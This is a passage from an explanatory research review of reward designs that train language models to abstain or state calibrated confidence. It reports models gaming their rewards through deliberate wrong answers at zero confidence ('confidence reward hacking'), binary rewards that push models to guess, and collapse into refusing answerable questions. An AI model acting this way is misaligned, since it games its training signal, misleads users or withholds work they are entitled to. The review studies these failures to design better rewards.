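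The earlier example of a railway station's opening year, with two right years, five wrong years and one "I don't know", shows how this changes training. The group's average is now −0.375 and its standard deviation is 0.86, which gives these advantages:

- each right year gets (1 + 0.375) / 0.86 = +1.60
- the "I don't know" gets (0 + 0.375) / 0.86 = +0.44, up from −0.58 with the binary reward
- each wrong year gets (−1 + 0.375) / 0.86 = −0.73

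Training now makes abstaining more likely, but it reinforces the right year more strongly. If the model learns the answer, more of the group's answers give the right year, the average rises above 0, and abstaining becomes less likely again.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. They also trained copies with a reward of −1 for both errors and abstentions, which GRPO's rescaling makes equivalent to the binary reward. Mohamadi and colleagues used penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 to train copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH. The table gives Wei and colleagues' results for models answering without access to documents, averaged over the four question sets, and some of the MATH results.

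| Test and model | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B | None (before training) | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| | Binary | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| | Penalty 1 | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| Factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B | None (before training) | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| | Binary | 29% | 71% | 1% |
| | Penalty 1 | 19% | 13% | 69% |
| MATH, Qwen3.5-4B | Penalty 0 | 89% | 11% | about 0% |
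| | Penalty 1 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| | Penalty 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% |

The Llama and Qwen2.5 rows are also some of the clearest evidence that training with a binary reward leads models to guess. It raised accuracy by five or six points, removed nearly all abstentions and increased wrong answers by about ten points. The copies trained with a penalty started from the same models and used the same questions.

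Most of the answers that the penalty removed were wrong. Llama gave about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than it did with the binary reward, so roughly 12% of the withheld answers would have been right. This is well below the 50% threshold, so withholding them was the better policy. The trade is less favourable on MATH at penalty 10, where the model gave up about 26 right answers per 100 problems to avoid 9 wrong ones. That makes sense only if errors are very harmful.

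The accuracy of the models trained with a penalty did not always stay above their threshold. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, Llama trained with penalty 1 was right on only 34% of the questions it attempted. It would have scored higher by abstaining on all of them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for an error. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. On CRAG, with documents supplied, wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16% as the reward for abstaining rose, and right answers fell from 58% to 57% to 51%. Wei and colleagues prefer the reward of 0 because it gives the largest margin of right answers over wrong ones. But that measure gives the same points as the reward scheme with 0 for abstaining,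 so it favours the model trained on that scheme. If each error loses three points instead of one, the model trained with 0.5 for abstaining scores higher.

A more targeted reward for abstaining did not help. For each training question, Wei and colleagues checked whether the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. If it had, they gave a reward of 1 for abstaining and −1 for anything else. This slightly lowered the average of right minus wrong answers, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute this to the list of unknown questions going out of date as the model learns.

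Mohamadi and colleagues used Knights and Knaves puzzles to test whether models abstain mainly on hard questions. In these puzzles, each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out which characters are liars. With no penalty for errors, Qwen3-1.7B got 84% right and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%, and the remaining 3% or so were errors and badly formatted replies. With penalties from 1 to 10, the models abstained on 5% to 15% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones.

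### Rewarding supported steps

A reward for the final answer can still reinforce a lucky guess. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *FaithRL* by also checking the reasoning. Each question comes with a set of documents, and for some questions they remove a document needed for the answer, so "I don't know" becomes the correct response.

FaithRL sets the size of the penalty from the starting model's performance. The reward for a correct response equals the starting model's error rate, the penalty for an error equals its rate of correct responses, and wrongly abstaining scores 0. On MuSiQue-Full, the training dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with 33% errors and 54% correct responses, so the penalty for an error would be about 1.6 times the reward for a correct response. A model that kept its original rates would receive an average reward of zero.

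A verifier checks whether each reasoning step is supported, meaning that it relies only on the documents needed for the answer. Training then reinforces only the supported steps in responses with a positive advantage and discourages only the unsupported steps in responses with a negative advantage.

The figures are averages over three question sets. "Correct" includes abstaining on an unanswerable question, so the third figure in each cell includes only abstentions on answerable ones.

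| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / wrong / wrongly abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / wrong / wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 30% / 7% | 68% / 16% / 16% |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 81% / 16% / 3% | 83% / 14% / 3% |
| TruthRL | 81% / 13% / 6% | 82% / 9% / 9% |
| FaithRL | 84% / 10% / 6% | 82% / 7% / 10% |

Even the right-or-wrong reward nearly halved Llama's errors, because it rewards "I don't know" on the unanswerable questions. Song and colleagues likewise found that a few such questions can restore abstention. FaithRL reduces errors by two or three points more than TruthRL.

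FaithRL's effect on the reasoning is larger. The share of supported reasoning steps rose from 51% to 83% while Qwen was training with FaithRL, and hardly changed with the other two rewards. However, FaithRL needs training data that identifies the evidence for each question, and few ordinary questions come with that.

### When a model stops answering

A penalty for errors can also make a model withhold answers that are probably correct. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and abstaining scores 0. If a model is 90% sure on half of its questions and 30% sure on the rest, answering earns 0.6 on average on the first half and −1.8 on the second. The best policy is to answer only the first half, which averages 0.3 overall. But a model that answers everything averages −0.6, so it would also gain by abstaining on everything, and that may be easier to learn than telling the two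 halves apart.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse how a model can get stuck almost always saying "I don't know". The reward's effect on the decision to answer is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The effect of the usual penalty for drifting from the original model contains the same factor. So once the model rarely answers, neither the reward nor this penalty does much to make it answer more often.

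This failure is easy to miss because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress. Within ten training steps, models in Che and colleagues' experiments stopped answering questions they could still solve. In the only run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model eventually began answering again.

The proof applies only when answering every question loses points on average and the decisions to answer different questions depend on a shared signal with a limited range. A model that could adjust its decision for each question separately would not collapse. The theorem does not cover an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models.

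Still, the logic puzzles fit the account. The scores that Mohamadi and colleagues report imply that the model trained without a penalty got about 16% of puzzles wrong. At that error rate, answering every puzzle gains points overall if the penalty for an error is 5 but loses them if it is 10 or 20. The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and then fell to 10% by step 300. The models trained with penalties of 5 or less did not collapse into abstention.

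Other kinds of training can have this effect too. Wei and colleagues used R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" for questions it got wrong on every attempt. After this training on factual questions, Llama's score on the school maths problems in GSM8K fell from 83% to 2%, and it abstained on 91% of them. The model trained with TruthRL solved 85% and abstained on 3%, so learning to abstain on factual questions does not have to harm other skills.

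The opposite failure occurs when the starting model never abstains, so there are no abstentions to reinforce. Each group then contains only right and wrong answers. After GRPO's rescaling, rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, so training with a penalty is identical to ordinary outcome-reward training. Even if the model abstains 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain an abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore tell the model in every training prompt that it may abstain.

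### How GRPO can cancel the penalty

GRPO can cancel the effect of a larger error penalty, which should otherwise make a model more cautious. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, a penalty of 1 per error gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each error −0.58. A penalty of 9 spreads the rewards further apart, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages are the same.

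The penalty's size likewise has no effect in any group with only two different rewards, so it matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked the groups during training and found that such mixed groups were rare and became rarer.

Che and colleagues calculate what happens when a model seldom answers. If a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer gets +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty for errors. This has the same effect as training with a penalty of 1 and a confidence threshold of 50%. Even with the penalty set at 4.5, for a threshold of 82%, the model would still learn to give answers that it is only 60% sure of.

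This may also explain why FaithRL's carefully chosen penalty makes little difference by itself. In Gui and colleagues' tests with Qwen, FaithRL's reward without the checks on reasoning gave 80% correct answers and 9% wrong ones, close to TruthRL's 82% and 9%. Both methods use GRPO with the division.

### Thresholds a model was not trained on

No single penalty suits every use. On the logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scores 0.84 when errors lose no points and −2.36 when each error loses 20. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scores 0.56 when each error loses 20. A developer could train several models and choose between them. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried querying the most cautious model first and moving to a less cautious one after each abstention. On MATH, a sequence of four models got 89% right and 7% wrong, but the model trained with a penalty of 1 did about as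 well alone, with 88% right and 6% wrong.

A single model that follows whatever threshold the user states would be more convenient. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) aimed to train such a model. At a threshold of t, it should be right on more than a fraction t of the questions it answers. It should have been able to answer less than a fraction t of the questions it declines correctly. When t is 0, it should lose no accuracy.

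They first tried the direct method with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each maths problem, they drew a random threshold t, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t / (1 − t). The model abstained about equally often at every threshold. It abstained too often when t was 0 and still gave wrong answers when t was 1.

Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success when they varied the stated penalty on MATH. Abstention rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across their separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the penalties they used, did slightly better overall. The changing penalty seems to have acted partly as noise during training.

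Wu and colleagues then trained the model to write a confidence percentage with each answer instead. They applied the threshold afterwards, replacing any answer whose confidence fell below it with an abstention. Their reward averages the score over all possible thresholds, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, accuracy without abstention rose from 29% to 40%, compared with 36% after ordinary outcome-reward training.

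At a 50% threshold, the model either gave a wrong answer or withheld a right one in 66% of cases before training, 61% after ordinary training and 22% after confidence training. So the confidence-trained model gave wrong answers to at most 22% of the problems and abstained on at least 39%.

The improvement carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, accuracy without abstention was about 6% before and after this training. Judging by Wu and colleagues' figures, wrong answers at the 50% threshold fell from at least 80% of questions to between 40% and 46%, a large drop for a model trained only on maths. But at most 11% of the answers it still gave were right, and the threshold required more than 50%.

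He and colleagues returned to the direct method and trained one model to follow stated thresholds. They stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, so that a larger penalty has a larger effect. Very large penalties can then dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, a correct answer scores 0.1 instead of 1, and a wrong answer scores −0.9 instead of −9. The scaling doesn't change which answers are worth giving, because the ratio of reward to penalty stays the same.

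When they put the division back, the model abstained at almost the same rate at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, as in Wu and colleagues' failed attempt. The division may not explain every failure, though. Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiments used a version of GRPO without it, and if their MATH experiments did too, the weak response on MATH must have another cause.

With He and colleagues' method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained on about 19% of questions when the prompt stated a threshold of 0.1, and about 49% when the threshold was 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight tests. By contrast, a model trained with TruthRL's fixed penalty barely changed its behaviour when the threshold changed.

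The new model also responded to thresholds higher than any used in training, which went up to 0.90. On AIME problems, its abstention rate kept rising smoothly as the threshold increased from 0.90 to 0.95. Accuracy on the answered problems generally met the stated threshold.

It did much worse on factual recall. For a larger Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the table shows how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the stated threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9.

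| Test | Shortfall after ordinary outcome-reward training | Shortfall after training on stated thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 22 points | 0 points |
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 4 points | 1 point |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 11 points | 7 points |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist facts) | 27 points | 21 points |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 37 points | 37 points |

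The model follows the threshold best on maths and HotpotQA, which it was trained on. When it had to answer every question in SimpleQA Verified, it got only about 8% right. He and colleagues point out that missing knowledge leaves less room to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. But the model could have avoided most of the shortfall by abstaining more. Although it had learned to follow a stated threshold, it hadn't learned to recognise which facts it lacked.

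## Which rewards make honest confidence the best policy?

A reward makes honest confidence the best policy if it scores the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule and gives enough credit for a right answer. If the credit is too small, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose and stating zero confidence. One simple reward that meets both conditions gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence.

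### Proper scoring rules

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to score weather forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale. His score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

A scoring rule is proper if an honest statement of confidence gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery's 2007 paper on strictly proper scoring rules is a standard reference.

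The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and q the confidence the model states. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the last term. The other term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the smallest expected error.

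The absolute difference isn't proper, though it looks just as reasonable. If a model is 70% sure and states a confidence of q, its average absolute error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is smallest when q is 1, so the model does best by claiming certainty.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) shows that the difference matters in training. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, models trained with GRPO gave at least 99% confidence to between 60.6% and 68.5% of their wrong answers. Training with a Brier score on the probabilities they gave to the possible answers lowered that share to between 0.3% and 1.2%. A linear score on the same probabilities, which is improper in the same way as the absolute difference, again pushed confidence towards the extremes. Making a reward depend on the model's probabilities is therefore not enough to prevent extreme confidence. On another task, a small model's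 confidence became extreme even with the Brier score, and a logarithmic score worked better.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the other common proper rule. It gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, and it has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

### Why calibration can't be the only reward

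A language model chooses the answer it rates its confidence in, whereas a weather forecaster cannot control whether it rains. If the reward is only the negative squared error of the stated confidence, the model can therefore get the highest possible reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. With honestly stated confidence, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.25 on average, and one with a 90% chance earns −0.09.

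Models learn to use this loophole in practice. Damani and colleagues trained a model for accuracy, then trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four sets of questions. With either the Brier score or the log score as the only reward for its answers, it got at most 0.03% right on any set.

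One remedy is to apply the calibration reward only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence, as *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) does, so that the reward can't change how the model answers. When Damani and colleagues tried this, accuracy stayed at 62%. But the model needs separate training to answer well, and its calibration was worse than when they trained answering and confidence together.

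### Adding credit for a right answer

To train both together, Damani and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the squared error. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is p minus the average squared error from the proof above:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

When the model states its true chance of being right, p, the second term is zero and the expected reward is p². For example, if a model has a 30% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.09 if it states 30% confidence, −0.40 if it states 100%, and 0 if it states 0%.

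Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. Suppose it assigns a 40% probability to a railway station having opened in 1887 and 30% to 1889. It can earn an average of 0.16 by answering 1887 and 0.09 by answering 1889.

The probability p describes the model's uncertainty. The station's opening year is already fixed, so 1887 is either right or wrong. Honest confidence is the best estimate the model can make with the information and computing time it has.

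This reward does not teach a model to abstain. If the grader counts "I don't know" as wrong, that answer earns at most 0, while a random guess at a birthday, given with an honest confidence of 1 in 365, earns about 0.0000075 on average. To maximize its reward, the model should guess and label the guess as almost certainly wrong. Someone must then decide which answers are too doubtful to show.

It also does little to reward improvement on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under a binary reward. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note that right and wrong answers both receive 0 when the stated confidence is zero, and they suspect that this overlap makes learning sensitive to the training data. They tried weighting the squared error by one third, and also designed a reward that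 is always at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one.

### When a deliberate error pays more

Honest answers can earn less than deliberate errors if the calibration penalty is too large relative to the credit for a correct answer. Suppose the model has a probability p of being right and reports it honestly. If k is the weight on the squared error, its expected reward is (1 − k)p + kp². With k = 2, this is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better to give one when p is in that range.

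The log score has a similar effect. A right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An honest answer therefore earns less on average than a deliberate error if its chance of being right is below about 65%. The table gives the expected reward for an honest answer under each scheme.

| Chance of being right | Credit minus squared error | Credit minus twice the squared error | Credit plus log score |
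|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Tan and colleagues call this loophole *confidence reward hacking*. The model can benefit without giving up completely. Suppose it has a 20% chance of being right and the squared error counts double. If it tries its best and states 20% confidence, it earns −0.12 on average. If it instead writes gibberish half the time and always states 10%, it is right 10% of the time, so it is still perfectly calibrated, but it earns −0.08.

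Damani and colleagues built a small task to show the log score's loophole. The model gets up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and has to predict the next draw. It can also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the squared-error reward, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. With the log score, it almost always gave the invalid answer, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero.

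They prove that any bounded proper scoring rule can work if the credit for a right answer is large enough. The credit must be at least the most by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence. For the squared error, this difference is at most 1, so 1 point is just enough. Twice the squared error is still bounded, but it requires 2 points. Che and colleagues likewise conclude that correctness must carry more weight than the scoring rule, though equal weights are sufficient for the ordinary squared error.

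For the log score, the difference grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed credit is enough at every confidence level. A minimum confidence solves this in practice. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest confidence models could state was about 0.5%. With that minimum and a log-score weight of about 0.19, a deliberate error never increases the expected reward.

### A general test for rewards

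Tan and colleagues give a test for any reward that depends only on whether the answer is right and on the stated confidence. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Both functions must be smooth. The reward resists hacking if and only if it meets two conditions:

- c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0 at every confidence, where f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases
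- f is at least as large as g as confidence approaches zero

The first condition makes honesty optimal. Here f′ and g′ are the rates at which the rewards change as confidence rises. If the model slightly overstates its confidence, its gain when it is right exactly cancels its loss when it is wrong. As it moves further from its true confidence, the losses exceed the gains.

The second condition makes effort worthwhile. An honest model's expected reward is c × f(c) + (1 − c) × g(c). When the first condition holds, this reward changes with c at a rate of f(c) − g(c), so a better chance of being right increases it as long as the reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one at the same confidence. That gap cannot shrink as confidence rises, so it is enough to check that it is positive when confidence is near zero.

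This makes a proposed reward easy to check. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the squared error is subtracted from every score, f and g are both 0 at zero confidence, so the reward just passes. If the squared error is doubled, f is −1 and g is 0, so it fails. The binary reward never favours a deliberate error, but it passes only weakly because f and g are flat, which makes every stated confidence equally good. For honest confidence to score strictly higher than any other, f must rise and g must fall across the whole range of stated confidence.

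### Scoring rules as averaged thresholds

The reward for honest confidence is closely related to penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a model states its confidence c in an answer, and an examiner then picks a threshold t at random. If c is above t, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −t / (1 − t). Otherwise, the answer counts as an abstention and earns 0.

A model that is 30% sure of its answer gains points on average when the answer counts at a threshold below 30%, and loses points on average when it counts at a threshold above 30%. If the model states 30%, the answer counts at every threshold below 30% and at none above. If it states 60%, the answer also counts at thresholds between 30% and 60%, where the model loses points on average. If it states 10%, the answer doesn't count at thresholds between 10% and 30%, where the model would have gained.

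To turn this into a reward, one averages the score over all thresholds, with a weight w(t) for each:

- a right answer earns f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt
- a wrong answer earns g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t / (1 − t) dt

The weight 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, gives f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c², which is Damani and colleagues' reward. With equal weights, the reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid, because it behaves like half of Damani and colleagues' reward at low confidence and like the log score at high confidence.

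They prove that every average of this kind resists hacking. They also prove the converse, that every smooth reward that resists hacking is such an average plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones. Penalties with an abstention threshold and proper scoring rules with credit for correctness therefore lead to the same family of rewards.

Wu and colleagues used this idea to avoid the instability of training on randomly drawn thresholds. They scaled down the scores so that no penalty could become extremely large. Averaging the scaled scores with equal weight on every threshold gave a reward similar to the Brier score, and putting more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 gave one similar to the log score.

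A developer might want the model to give up when its confidence is low, especially if a false answer could do harm. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting f(p) from the reward for a right answer and g(p) from the reward for a wrong one, where p is the confidence below which the model should abstain. With Damani and colleagues' reward, however, this sets the threshold too high. An honest answer with chance x of being right then earns (x − p)² on average, while giving up by making a deliberate error with zero confidence earns p². Giving up therefore earns more whenever x is below 2p, so a developer who wanted the model to abstain below 30% confidence would encourage it to abstain below 60%.

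### Hacking in real training runs

Tan and colleagues also trained models to see whether they would exploit these loopholes. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which wrote its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are sets of maths problems. In the modified version of HotpotQA, easy questions come with both documents needed for the answer, medium questions with one and hard questions with neither. Each cell gives accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

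| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 95 / 75 / 32% | 53 / 39 / 42% | 63 / 43 / 21% |
| Credit minus squared error | 95 / 75 / 31% | 51 / 38 / 40% | 63 / 42 / 20% |
| Credit minus twice the squared error | 95 / 75 / 32% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 53 / 23 / 10% |
| Credit plus log score | 94 / 70 / 27% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 20 / 6 / 2% |
| Credit plus log score, weight 0.19 | 95 / 74 / 31% | 53 / 41 / 43% | 63 / 42 / 21% |
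| Brier-log hybrid | 95 / 75 / 32% | 33 / 23 / 29% | 61 / 40 / 19% |

On modified HotpotQA, doubling the squared error cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this difference because a model gains by giving up where it is least likely to be right. The log score lowered accuracy more, consistent with its higher boundary of 65%. By the end of training, a model that had given up wrote answers such as "Unknown" with zero confidence.

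On BigMath, doubling the squared error did almost no harm, even on hard problems, where the model's average accuracy was far below 50%. It also had almost no effect on ordinary HotpotQA, where all the documents are supplied. The model trained with the binary reward got about two thirds of the questions right on these two sets, and fewer than half on the two sets where hacking was severe. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines when hacking happens. One possible explanation is that a model that can't yet tell easy questions from hard ones learns a single policy for all of them. Giving up on everything then earns a higher reward only if the model's overall accuracy is below the boundary.

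Damani and colleagues found no sign of hacking when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the log score on their modified version of HotpotQA. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the squared-error reward. But every question in that test came with the necessary documents, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only when evidence was missing. Damani and colleagues suspect that hacking depends on the data and the size of the model.

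The reward is the same for "Unknown" and an invented date if both come with zero confidence. "Unknown" misleads no one, but a reader who sees the date without the confidence would take it as a fact.

The proofs also assume that training maximises the average reward. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which changes the relative size of the rewards, so Damani et al. and Tan et al. both removed that step.

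### Leaning towards caution or confidence

Several rewards make honesty optimal, but they differ in how much they penalize overstating and understating confidence. If a model is 70% sure, it loses an average of 0.04 points under Damani and colleagues' reward by stating either 50% or 90% instead. Under the Brier-log hybrid, it loses 0.05 by stating 50% and 0.13 by stating 90%. A model that can't estimate its chances precisely therefore scores better under the hybrid if it errs on the low side.

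Tan and colleagues arrange rewards on a spectrum, from the binary reward, which tolerates overconfidence, to the hybrid, which tolerates underconfidence. Damani and colleagues' reward is in the middle, and a family of rewards lies on each side of it. The threshold weights are proportional to (1 − t) / (1/k + t) on the overconfident side and (1 − t) / (1/k + 1 − t) on the underconfident side. A larger k increases the tolerance in either family.

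The table shows the reward lost by misstating a true confidence of 70%, followed by the results of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on BigMath. Accuracy was between 67% and 68% in every row.

| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 | +31.7 points | 0.317 | 0.53 |
| Overconfident side, k = 4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +3.8 points | 0.056 | 0.75 |
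| Credit minus squared error | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2.4 points | 0.024 | 0.82 |
| Underconfident side, k = 4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4.2 points | 0.044 | 0.83 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.5 points | 0.047 | 0.85 |

Average overconfidence mostly falls from the top of the table to the bottom, though the hybrid does not produce the most cautious model. The model was already overconfident before reinforcement learning, when it stated about 95% confidence on average and got only 25% of the problems right. Training with the binary reward raised its accuracy to 67% and its average confidence to 99%.

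Damani and colleagues' reward produced a low ECE, but the model's confidence was still too low on some problems and too high on others. It was 9 points too low on easy problems and 3 points too low on medium ones. Overall it was 2.4 points too high, which implies that it was roughly 20 points too high on hard problems. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the information available to the model doesn't always show how hard a problem is, and the reward can only encourage the model to use that information.

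A reward that resists hacking doesn't guarantee that training will go well. The Brier-log hybrid never makes a deliberate error the best policy, but on DeepMath-103K it lowered accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%, possibly because it gives little reward for trying when success is unlikely. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average under the hybrid, compared with 0.09 under Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.30 under the binary one.

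## How well calibrated are models trained on confidence rewards?

Confidence rewards make models much better calibrated than ordinary outcome rewards do, but results vary. On questions like those in training, a model's stated confidence typically differs from its accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points on average. On other kinds of question, the gap is typically 12 to 25 points, about half the gap after ordinary training. On unfamiliar tasks, most of the improvement seems to come from stating lower confidence overall rather than from recognising which answers are wrong.

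Two earlier methods rewarded confidence alone. SaySelf (Xu and colleagues, 2024) used the Brier score, and Rewarding Doubt (Stangel and colleagues, 2025) used a log score with a limit on its penalties. Damani and colleagues point out that neither team worked on reasoning tasks. They tried a version on HotpotQA, applying the calibration reward only to the part of the response about confidence. The model learned roughly how often it was right (ECE 0.08), but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53). Its Brier score of 0.24 is about what it would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 62%, its overall accuracy.

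### Training answers and confidence together

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one, and a third with neither, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

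The table compares this model with the base model and with one trained on the binary reward. The HotpotQA test questions came with all the evidence needed to answer them. The six other datasets cover trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
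| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training lowered ECE on HotpotQA only because it raised accuracy. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model's confidence was as uninformative on those datasets as on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.50.

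RLCR improved both measures with almost no loss of accuracy. It did best at detecting missing evidence, with an AUROC of 0.80 on new HotpotQA questions that had paragraphs removed.

RLCR training did not make the model state fewer falsehoods. When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, both trained models invented a winner, the ordinary model with 100% confidence and the RLCR model with 25%. Both models got about 12% of SimpleQA right, so a reader who ignored their stated confidence would see about as many wrong answers from either.

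### What the averages hide

The average ECE of 0.21 on other tasks combines very different results. The last column of the table below shows the Brier score that a model with the same accuracy would get if it gave its overall accuracy on the test as its confidence in every answer.

| Test | RLCR accuracy | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, RLCR | Brier score, RLCR | Brier score, same percentage every time |
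|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

On CommonsenseQA, the ordinary model looks well calibrated only because it is nearly certain of every answer and the test is easy. The RLCR model's calibration error there is mostly underconfidence. It was wrong on only 9% of the questions, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of its ECE of 0.30. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model was mostly overconfident.

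The model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, assuming it was consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident within each test. But its accuracy differed by 79 points between the two. The model seems to have learned to express moderate confidence on HotpotQA and continued to do so on tasks that were much harder or much easier.

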